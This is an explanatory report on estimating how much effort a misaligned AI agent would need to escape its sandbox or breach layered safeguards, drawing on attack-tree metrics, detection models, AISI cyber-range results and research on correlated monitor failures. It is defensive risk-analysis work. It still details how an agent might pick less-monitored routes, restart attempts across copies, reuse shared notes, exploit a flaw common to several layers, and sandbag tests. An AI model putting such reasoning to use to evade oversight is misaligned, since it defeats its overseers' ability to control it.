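Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, show that one procedure handles many other quantities as well. The analyst starts with the values of the single steps and works up to the goal, using one operation for alternatives and another for steps that the attacker needs together:

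| Quantity | Among alternatives | Where all steps are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | Minimum | Maximum |
| Lowest skill required | Minimum | Maximum |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Maximum | Product |

If a goal requires two separate tasks of 30 and 80 hours, one worker needs 110 hours, while two copies of an AI working in parallel need 80. Working in parallel doesn't save time when one step must be finished before the next can start, as when an agent must leave the sandbox before it can use the outside machine.

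The procedure is correct if the second operation distributes over the first. For cost, this means a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c), which is always true. The procedure's running time is proportional to the size of the tree. However, the diagram must be a true tree, in which no step serves two purposes.

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, give an example in which one step gets an intruder past two barriers. The intruder has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. Without it, distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. The simple procedure adds the cheaper option at each barrier, which gives $110, but an intruder who uses the badge twice pays only $100. The procedure would be right only if the intruder needed a new badge for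 each barrier. For an AI agent, a credential accepted by two layers would work like the badge.

Shared steps make the general problem much harder. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm turns the diagram into a chart of yes-or-no questions about which steps the attacker has taken, then goes through the chart once. The chart can be exponentially large, but it is often compact in practice, and the analyst can handle self-contained parts of the diagram separately. The simple procedure still gives the right answer for parallel time and skill, because counting a shared step twice doesn't change a maximum.

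### Detection as a second way for a step to end

So far the attacker can keep trying until something works, and with enough effort always succeeds. Detection means a step can also end with the attacker being caught. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models an attack that begins in a company's office network and ends at the devices that control a power grid. The attack has nine positions, and every hour the attacker moves forward, stays in place or is caught. The researchers took the probabilities from published studies and expert opinion, and described them as rough approximations.

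At the third position, for example, the attacker has a 22% chance each hour of moving on and a 65% chance of being caught. By the race formula, the chance of moving on before being caught is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.65), or about 25%. Multiplying these chances over all eight moves gives 3.9%, close to the researchers' figure of about 4% for an undetected attack.

In their model, however, detection only sends the attacker back to the start. An attacker who can keep restarting will very probably succeed, and according to the table of probabilities this takes about 100 hours on average. The same safeguards therefore allow a 4% chance of success if the first detection ends the attack for good, but almost certain success within weeks if the attacker can restart. For an AI agent, the end of a session amounts to a restart if another copy then takes up the same task.

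Detection can also change which route is best. In the two-route example, suppose the agent faces a detection rate of 0.01 per unit of effort, and that detection is final. Each step then succeeds with probability λ/(λ + 0.01). The chance of success is

0.05/0.06 × 0.02/0.03 = 56%

on route two, and about 45% on route one. If closer monitoring on route two raises the detection rate there to 0.05, the chance on that route falls to 14%. A cautious agent would then choose route one, although it costs 110 units instead of 70.

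Running many copies lets the agent work on both routes at once, which helps it against occasional reviews but can hurt it when every action is checked. If overseers review the whole system at random times, the detection rate stays at 0.01 however much the agent does, and its chance of success rises to 65%. If an automated check examines every action, working on both routes doubles the detection rate to 0.02, and the chance of success falls to 46%, lower than for route two alone.

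*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies random inspections in more detail. The defender doesn't know where the attacker is, so it plans as if a clone of the attacker stood at every node outside the target. Between inspections, each clone advances a random number of steps. The attacker may know exactly where the detectors are, have only a rough idea, or know nothing. On attack graphs of one computer network and two robotic systems, carefully chosen detector positions did significantly better than positions chosen by simple rules of thumb. The defender also did measurably better when the attacker didn't know those positions. They may be hard to hide from an agent that can read the developer's documentation or code.

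Outkin and colleagues found that making one step harder generally had little effect on the share of time the attacker spent in the final position, ready to act. Once past that step, the attacker faced no similar obstacle. They suggest adding more points at which an attack can fail or be set back. By their measure, detection was most efficient at the final position because the attacker stays there longest, but if it fails, the defender has no further chance to stop the attack.

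### Graphs for applications built on language models

Most published attack graphs for AI agents treat the agent as the victim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, draws a graph that starts with content an outsider controls, such as a web page, and ends with a harmful action by the agent. It places defences on the arrows, where a filter or validation step could stop the attack.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), the most complete tool of this kind, adapts MulVAL, an established program for drawing attack graphs of computer networks, to applications in which several language-model agents work together. The analyst enters facts about the application: which agents take input from users, which model and tools each agent uses, how the agents pass information to one another, and which safeguards are missing. Rules state what an attacker gains when certain conditions hold.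 The program links these rules into chains, in which the result of one step is a condition for the next.

A network analyst can look up known software flaws in public databases. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard equivalent for language models, so they started one with 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and attacks they ran themselves. Where possible, a record includes the share of attacks that succeeded, such as 64% for one attack on a small open model. ATAG scores a path by multiplying the values of the conditions that a step requires and taking the highest value among alternatives, much like the probability rule for attack trees.

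The researchers tested ATAG on a trip planner with three agents in a row and an email assistant with five agents. In the trip planner, one missing input check was enough to let false information pass through all three agents and reach the traveller. ATAG reproduced the attacks that the researchers had carried out on both applications. Because they had written the rules for these scenarios, the test shows that such a graph can represent attacks on groups of agents, but not that it would reveal an attack nobody had thought of.

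ATAG can describe the paths an attacker could take, but not how much effort each step requires. A step with a 64% success rate takes about 1.6 attempts on average if the attempts are independent, but the rate doesn't include the effort per attempt or the chance of raising an alarm. All agents in both applications also ran on the same model, so a weakness in one may well exist in the others. Multiplying their success rates could then make a long path look safer than it is.

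The starting point also needs to change. In both of ATAG's case studies, an outsider must first gain influence over an agent. A misaligned agent skips this step, so its route begins one or more arrows further along. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "agentic insider threat" and argues that classifications by attack type systematically misplace it because there is no external adversary. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), AI agents combine the characteristics of insider and outsider threats.

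A graph for a misaligned agent should therefore start with everything the developer has already given it: its account, its tools, and any notes or messages that survive from earlier sessions. Permission limits, the isolated environment and human review each guard particular arrows, as in the two-route example. An automated check adds a chance of detection to every arrow it covers. Detection may send the agent back to the workspace or end the attempt, depending on the response to the alarm. Training that makes a model refuse harmful actions is harder to place on the graph. If the estimate already assumes that the agent is trying to breach the safeguards, the analyst shouldn't also count its reluctance as a barrier along the route.

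### What the cheapest listed route can prove

Suppose the analyst has correctly estimated the effort required for every listed step, and the easiest listed route takes 70 units. The agent can take that route, so 70 units is an upper bound on the minimum effort needed for a breach. A route the analyst missed could make the true minimum lower than 70, but not higher.

Developers usually want to claim the opposite, that a breach would take at least a certain amount of effort. To support that claim, they need a step that no route can avoid. If every route to the confidential data had to end with the human review from the example, every route would take a mean effort of at least 100 units, whatever else the analyst had overlooked. The developer would still have to show that nothing bypasses the review, but that is a narrower task than finding every route through the system.

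The total-memory figure is an upper bound in the same sense, since an extra route can only lower it. The memoryless figure isn't an upper bound in this sense because an extra route can raise it, as happened repeatedly in Toulouse. Counting a shared step twice makes an estimate too high, just as missing a route does, so the $110 in the badge example is still a valid upper bound on the true $100. But wrong step costs can invalidate the bound. If the human review or the sandbox is harder to pass than the analyst assumed, the true minimum may be above the estimate.

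The bound also applies only to the breach that takes the least effort, and a particular agent may use much more. Ortalo and colleagues left out attempts that the attacker abandons, whereas a real agent will follow some dead ends. An agent that spends 200 units on dead ends before taking the 70-unit route uses 270 in total, but another copy that receives its notes could take that route directly.

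## Where the cost of each step comes from

The two-route example used invented rates, and the researchers in Toulouse gave each weakness one of four arbitrary rates. Attack trees don't supply their own starting values either, so the analyst has to find them elsewhere before doing the calculations that Kordy and colleagues describe.

### Formulas that count vulnerabilities

In April 2005 a team at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States had to estimate how much a security review had improved a small industrial control system. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, proposed a formula for the number of days an attacker needs to take over one machine. The analyst enters the attacker's skill level, from novice to expert, and the number of known vulnerabilities on the machine. The formula then averages over three situations:

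- The attacker already has an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The attack takes one day.
- The vulnerability is known, but the attacker has to find or write the exploit. Each try takes 5.8 days.
- The attacker can use none of the known vulnerabilities and has to wait for a new one. This takes an expert 21 days on average and a novice 193.

The model assumes that an expert can use every known vulnerability. For a machine with V of them, where V is at least 1, the expert's average time in days is therefore

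T = P × 1 + (1 − P) × 5.8, where P = 1 − exp(−450V/9447).

P is the probability that the expert already has a suitable exploit. In the model, an expert has 450 exploits, and the public database listed 9,447 vulnerabilities at the time. With 19 vulnerabilities, P is about 60% and T is about 2.9 days.

*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) labels each arrow of an attack graph with the time an attacker needs for that step. Before the system's security was improved, an expert's quickest route to controlling the equipment took 5.9 days: one for reconnaissance, 2.9 for the weakest machine and two for the final step. The improvements removed 86% of the system's vulnerabilities but only 8 of the 19 on that machine, so the expert's time there rose only to 3.8 days. Across all targets and skill levels, the quickest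 route became only about 3% to 30% longer.

By the same formula, removing 18 of the 19 vulnerabilities would raise the expert's time to 5.6 days, and removing the last one would raise it to 21. Most of those 21 days come from the average gap between newly found vulnerabilities, which the team took from a study of operating systems. A sandbox built in-house has no entries in a public database, so the formula would estimate that an expert needs 21 days to escape from it, however well it worked.

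The other inputs were also rough. McQueen and colleagues "somewhat arbitrarily" assumed that an attacker with a ready exploit would need one day. One experiment had suggested about four hours, and a security specialist had written that it took a few days. They said that nobody had validated the resulting estimates.

Later versions fix parts of the formula. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (Leversage and Byres, 2008) divides the system into zones and offers the result for comparing designs, a more modest use than predicting an actual time. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger et al., 2018) corrects mathematical errors and calculates separate times for different kinds of attack, such as reading data or interrupting a service.

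Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2022), in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, updated the model's inputs with 2,740 vulnerabilities in industrial equipment. They estimated that gaining unauthorised access to an operator's control screen would take an expert 5 days, an intermediate attacker 15, a beginner 97 and a novice 3,594. Nearly all of the novice's ten years comes from waiting for a new vulnerability they can use. In the model, a novice has a 57% chance of running out of options and then waits about 17 years, because new vulnerabilities of this kind appeared every 322 days on average and a novice is assumed to be able to use only one in 20.

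Their version also uses the severity scores that security organisations publish for each vulnerability, although these scores predict poorly which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt ranked six attacks from quickest to slowest, and their order differed from an earlier study's ranking by frequency of success. The attack that came third in the earlier study came last in theirs. They also note that the formula cannot cover password guessing or deceiving staff, because neither exploits a vulnerability listed in a database. For the same reason, it cannot cover an AI agent misusing a permission that its developer gave it by mistake.

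### Asking experts

These formulas often depend on an expert's opinion. McQueen and colleagues had one team member assess 20 vulnerabilities against written criteria to find out what share each type of attacker could use. Under those criteria, a novice could use a vulnerability that needed no code, or only trivial code that was already available, but only an expert could use one if the available code needed significant changes. The team member judged that novices could use 15% of the vulnerabilities, beginners 30%, intermediate attackers 55% and experts 100%.

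The novice's 15% rests on only three vulnerabilities out of 20. Even if the expert judged every case correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Over that range, the formula's estimate for a novice who is waiting for a new vulnerability falls from about 940 days to about 70, compared with 193 days at 15%.

Many organisations have experts rate the likelihood of an attack as low, medium or high rather than estimate a number. *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk* (Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that such ratings depend strongly on the expert and can put risks in the wrong order.

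A more careful method is Roger Cooke's "classical model", which engineers have used to study nuclear accidents and other rare failures. Each expert gives three estimates of a quantity, such as the hours a step will take: a low value that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Experts receive more weight if their ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time and are no wider than necessary. Test questions are hard to find for AI breaches because few steps have a known cost.

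The way the analyst combines experts' estimates can matter as much as which experts give them. Suppose one expert thinks a step takes 10 hours on average and another thinks it takes 1,000. The ordinary average is 505 hours. The geometric mean, which treats tenfold errors in either direction alike, is 100 hours. If the analyst instead averages the success rates, 0.1 and 0.001 per hour, the mean time is about 20 hours. For an agent with 50 hours available, these three averages imply a 9%, 39% and 92% chance of success, respectively.

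It is better to run the attack graph once with each expert's opinion. If the two experts are equally credible, the chance of success within 50 hours is the average of 99% and 5%, or 52%. The developer also learns that the estimate depends almost entirely on which expert is right.

### Exercises and product tests

The analyst can time people as they attack a system in an exercise. Di Tizio and colleagues propose using "capture the flag" contests, in which teams try to break into machines set up for the purpose. Participants first answer questions about their skills and receive training. They then attack the network, and outside evaluators decide whether each team succeeded. The analyst records either the share of teams that succeeded or the time from the start of the attack to the breach.

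Contests let the analyst see failed attacks and undetected successes, which records of real attacks leave out. But the contestants may not be representative of real attackers. Students and professionals keep attacking until the contest ends, while many criminals would move on to an easier target. A misaligned agent is more like a contestant in this respect, because it usually has only one system to escape from.

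An estimate of how long a step takes should include the hours worked by teams that ran out of time. Suppose ten teams have eight hours each, and four succeed after 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours. The other six work for 48 hours in total without a breach. Under the constant-rate model, the right estimate is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, (16 + 48)/4, or 16 hours. Averaging only the successful teams' times would give four hours and make the step look four times as easy.

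The US research organisation MITRE keeps ATT&CK, a catalogue of how real attackers behave. Its ATT&CK Evaluations test security products by imitating the steps of a known hacking group and recording which products detect each step. Outkin and colleagues also built a version of their power-grid attack model from the results for 12 vendors. If nine of the 12 products detected a step, the researchers set its probability of detection at 75%.

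They modelled three defenders. The least capable reacts only to signs of attack that somebody has already catalogued, the next also investigates specific alerts, and the most capable also follows up vague ones. In one variant of the attack, the probabilities that the most capable defender detects the five steps with data before the goal were 75%, 50%, 17%, 8% and 42%. The chance that the attacker gets through undetected is then

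0.25 × 0.50 × 0.83 × 0.92 × 0.58 = 0.055, or about 6%.

Against the least capable defender it was about 80%. In the other variant, even the most capable defender let about 20% of attacks through.

The 75% is a share of products, though, and a company normally uses one product for all steps. If the same six of 12 products detect two different steps, a company with one of the other six will miss both. Multiplying the steps' probabilities treats the company as if it picked a new product at random for each step. The data also contain no useful timings, so Outkin and colleagues assumed that every step either succeeds or leads to immediate detection. The Evaluations can therefore help estimate exposure, but not how many hours or dollars an attacker would spend.

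### What a flaw sells for

In 2002, computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost in dollars of finding and exploiting a flaw in it. To measure this, the owner can offer a reward for a new flaw and raise the offer until somebody claims it. If a $50,000 reward attracts no claim and a $60,000 reward does, the cost of finding a flaw probably lies between the two.

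An unclaimed reward is evidence about a step's cost only if capable people knew about the reward and thought it worth trying for. When someone does claim a reward, they may have been lucky. Many companies now run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but they usually set rewards by the severity of the flaw instead of raising them until someone responds. Researchers may accept less than their costs because earning a bounty also builds their reputation.

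Exploit brokers, who resell to governments and others, pay according to what a buyer can do with a flaw. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Such an exploit might work on millions of phones, whereas a flaw in one developer's sandbox works only there. The sandbox flaw could take just as much skill to find and still have almost no market price. A developer who wants a price for flaws in its own sandbox would have to create the market by offering a bounty.

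### AI agents on simulated networks

The most direct evidence comes from letting AI agents attempt the steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent must complete a long chain of steps without human help. In *The Last Ones*, the agent attacks a company network in 32 steps. In *Cooling Tower*, it attacks an industrial control system, and in *Zero Energy*, it attacks a corporate network with stronger security.

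| Date (2026) | Range | Model | Result | Budget or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 of 32 steps on average | About £65 per attempt |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens |
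| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never completed | Not stated |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Completed in 11 of 11 finished runs | Not stated |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed in 12 of 12 runs | About $50 for the fastest run |

The March figures come from *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's tests, which also estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the 32 steps. The May results are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the latest are in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

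In the two older ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, much as a deployed agent starts with an account. AISI also planted a route through *The Last Ones* but not through *Zero Energy*, where the models had to find their own. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, and 12 failures in 12 runs imply a rate of at most 22%.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $50 figure is therefore close to a best case. An analyst needs the total spent on all runs divided by the number of successes. For example, if 10 attempts cost £65 each and 6 succeeded, each success would cost about £108.

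AISI also disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards. This makes the result less informative about misuse by members of the public, but it suits an estimate of breach effort, where the agent is assumed to be trying. However, the estimate needs to allow for a model that deliberately underperforms in tests.

None of the ranges had active defenders, so the results show how long an attack takes but not how likely it is to be detected. Suppose a security team detects intruders at a constant rate, taking ten hours on average. An agent that needs 5.3 hours then has a 59% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the team takes one hour on average, the chance is 0.5% for the same $50 run.

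A limit on compute can make a step look harder than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on *The Last Ones* with 10 million tokens and 15.6 with 100 million, and AISI expected results to keep improving beyond that. In another post, AISI says that extra compute rarely changed results until recently, so older tests with tight limits may have measured the models of their time accurately but would understate what current models can do.

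Analysts can use AISI's shorter tasks to estimate the cost of steps that no range contains. AISI has estimated how long a human expert would need for each task, and timed experts on more than a third of them. Of the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, using at most 2.5 million tokens each time. At $40 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's newest models, each attempt would cost at most $100. An analyst who judges that a step would take an expert a day could start from this figure if the step resembles AISI's tasks.

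Real software can be much harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security risks, describes the company's tests of the model on real products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. Its successful runs were much cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This comparison omits the money spent on failed runs, just as the four-hour average in the contest omitted failures.

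### The price of one discovery

A developer most wants to know the cost of finding a flaw that experts have looked for and missed. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports one such cost. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

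That sum leaves out the researcher's salary. It also covers only finding a mathematical weakness. For a complete breach, an attacker would still have to use the weakness to forge a signature.

A single success gives only a rough estimate of the average cost. Under the constant-rate model, one discovery after $100,000 of effort is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average cost anywhere from about $27,000 to about $4 million. Even this range assumes that the researchers chose the target in advance and would also have reported a failure. If ten similar projects each spent $100,000 and only the one that made a discovery published its result, the published cost would be $100,000, but the cost per discovery across all ten would be $1 million.

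The HAWK result is more conclusive as a refutation of the claim that such a discovery must cost at least $1 million in model use.

### How quickly a price expires

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a step that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 after one year and about $5,900 after two. The cost would halve roughly every three months, so an estimate made in spring would be badly out of date by winter.

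Epoch's rate applies to computation. If $800,000 of the $1 million pays for computation and $200,000 for people and equipment, the total cost falls to about $262,000 after one year and about $205,000 after two, and hardly falls after that. Cheaper computation doesn't reduce waiting time or the risk of detection. The developer can also use cheaper models to find and repair flaws first, which may leave only the harder ones for an attacker.

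A benchmark is also a fixed set of questions, and the cost of reaching a given score starts to fall only once some model can reach it. Before that, no amount of money is enough, so a steady yearly rate can't describe the jump from failure to success. On *Zero Energy*, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time and needed only about $50 in its fastest run.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Any estimate of a step's cost should therefore include the date and the model's name, and developers should recalculate it whenever a stronger model becomes available.

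### First discovery and later use

Finding a flaw is expensive once. Using it again may cost almost nothing. If discovery costs D and each use costs r, the average cost over n uses is

D/n + r.

If D is $100,000 and r is $50, a single breach costs $100,050, but 1,000 breaches cost an average of $150 each. In the time-to-compromise formula, an expert likewise needs 21 days if no vulnerability is known, but only one day if a working exploit is already available.

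The lower cost applies to an AI agent as soon as it learns of the flaw. It may learn from notes left by another copy or from a published report in its training data. If discovering the flaw cost $100,000, that figure covers only the first sandbox escape. The second costs $50 unless the developer has fixed the flaw or kept knowledge of it from spreading.

An analyst therefore needs to know whether a test measured the cost of finding a way in or the cost of reusing one. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on *Zero Energy* began without notes from the others, the model had to discover a way in on every run, and the $50 includes the cost of that discovery. A thirteenth run with the notes from the first would probably have cost less.

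## How shared weaknesses change the arithmetic of layers

The step costs in an attack graph and the miss rates of single layers describe each safeguard on its own. When layers share a weakness, the chance that they all miss an attack can be far higher than the product of their separate miss rates, and a breach can cost far less than the sum of the step costs.

### Attacks that are hard for both layers

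In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) derive the rate at which two intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack) both miss an attack. The derivation applies equally to two automated checks on an AI agent's actions.

Let θ_A(x) be the probability that check A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the same probability for check B. Averaged over all attacks, these give the ordinary miss rates, Q_A and Q_B. Suppose that for any single attack the two checks fail independently, so both miss attack x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). If P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, then

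P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, the average of the products minus the product of the averages. It is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks.

Suppose 90% of an agent's harmful actions are plain and 10% are well disguised, and each check misses 4% of the plain ones and 64% of the disguised ones. Each check's miss rate is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64, or 10%, so multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The true rate is

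0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64² = 0.0424,

or about 4.2%. The covariance supplies 3.24 percentage points of this.

Checks A and B tend to miss the same actions, even though neither influences the other. If A misses an action, the probability that the action was disguised rises from 10% to 64%. B misses 64% of disguised actions and 4% of others, so its probability of missing this one is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.04, or about 42%, instead of 10%. Running the checks on separate machines doesn't help, because disguised actions are still hard for both to catch.

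The covariance can also be negative. Suppose A misses 2% of harmful code changes and 40% of harmful data transfers, B misses 40% and 2%, and the two kinds of action are equally common. Each check misses 21% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 4.4%. If the checks fail independently within each kind, the true joint miss rate is 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity", in which each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. A developer who chooses the two checks with the lowest average miss rates may get a worse pair.

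### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

This result comes from research on software that must not fail. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the outputs hides any one team's mistake. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results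 with those of a reference program.

Twenty-three of the programs were each right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

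Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen. They let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from independent coins.

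That difference is tiny, but it grows when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the very hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but because the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, reaching that level takes 17 programs.

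*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between these functions replaces the variance. In this model, using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that it makes a negative correlation at least theoretically possible.

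Using different AI systems may not make methods different enough to fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification, using models from several developers and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them.

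Redundancy still helped a great deal. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. A developer who has several AI models write the code for its safeguards can expect a similar benefit, but shouldn't calculate it by multiplying the individual failure rates.

### Correlation and the common-cause share

Nobody can measure θ(x) for every possible attack, so analysts usually summarise the overlap in one number. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p_A and p_B whose misses have correlation ρ:

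P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)].

For two layers that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.4, this is

0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046,

or 4.6% instead of 1%. A correlation of this size is realistic: Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a median of 0.43 between AI models that judge agents' actions. The second layer is still worth having, since it reduces the miss rate from 10% to 4.6%.

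The correlation can look reassuringly low when the layers' miss rates differ. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 10%, the highest possible correlation is

√[(0.01 × 0.90)/(0.10 × 0.99)] = 0.30.

At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing to the stack. Yet a correlation of 0.30 looks like only a moderate overlap. Yang therefore reports each correlation alongside the maximum that the miss rates allow.

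With three layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate. If each layer misses 10% and each pair jointly misses 4.6%, all three could jointly miss anywhere from zero to 4.6%. An analyst needs to either measure all three together or make a further assumption.

Reliability engineers often make that assumption with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other components. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, takes it from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and applies it to layers of AI safeguards. For n layers with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is approximately

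βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers layers that happen to fail together. With three layers, a miss rate of 10% and a β of 10%, the result is

0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107,

or about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for fully independent layers. Common causes account for more than nine tenths of it. A fourth layer with the same vulnerability would reduce the total only to 1.01%, whereas halving β would reduce it to about 0.6% with the three layers already in place.

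The formula is simple because it assumes that a common cause defeats either every layer or none. It leaves out weaknesses that defeat two layers but not the third, and the analyst still has to find a value for β.

The word "correlation" also needs checking before anyone compares estimates. *CivicShield* uses a second formula, which it calls a heuristic, that moves between the independent result and the miss rate of the worst layer. For the two 10% layers and a "correlation factor" of 0.4, it gives

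0.01^0.6 × 0.1^0.4 = 0.025,

or 2.5%. The exact formula gives 4.6% for the same number, because the two 0.4s measure different things.

### One flaw that opens three layers

Shared weaknesses affect an attacker's effort as well as the layers' miss rates. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server takes 13 times the effort of guessing one. If all the servers share a defect, an attacker who has breached one can breach the other 12 with almost no extra effort. In a worse case, an attacker who controls one server can use it to corrupt the whole set, so each added server gives the attacker another place to start.

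Suppose that an AI agent has to pass three layers at a cost of 100 units each, or 300 in total. There may also be a single flaw, perhaps in software on which all three layers run, that opens all of them for 120 units. If the flaw exists with probability 0.2 and the agent knows whether it does, the mean cost is

0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 120 = 264.

The mean cost of a breach is 264, only 12% below 300, but the actual cost is 300 four times in five and 120 one time in five. A developer who compared the mean with an agent's budget of 150 would conclude that the agent could not complete a breach, when it has a 20% chance of doing so.

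Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the flaw exists and must spend the full 120 units to find out. If it looks for the flaw first and attacks the layers one by one only if there isn't one, its mean cost is 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 420, or 360 units. An agent with plenty of resources would do better to ignore the flaw and spend 300 units attacking the layers. An agent limited to 150 units would look for the flaw because it doesn't have the 300 units that the other plan requires. If the flaw's probability is above 40%, looking first has the lower mean cost for the agent with plenty of resources too.

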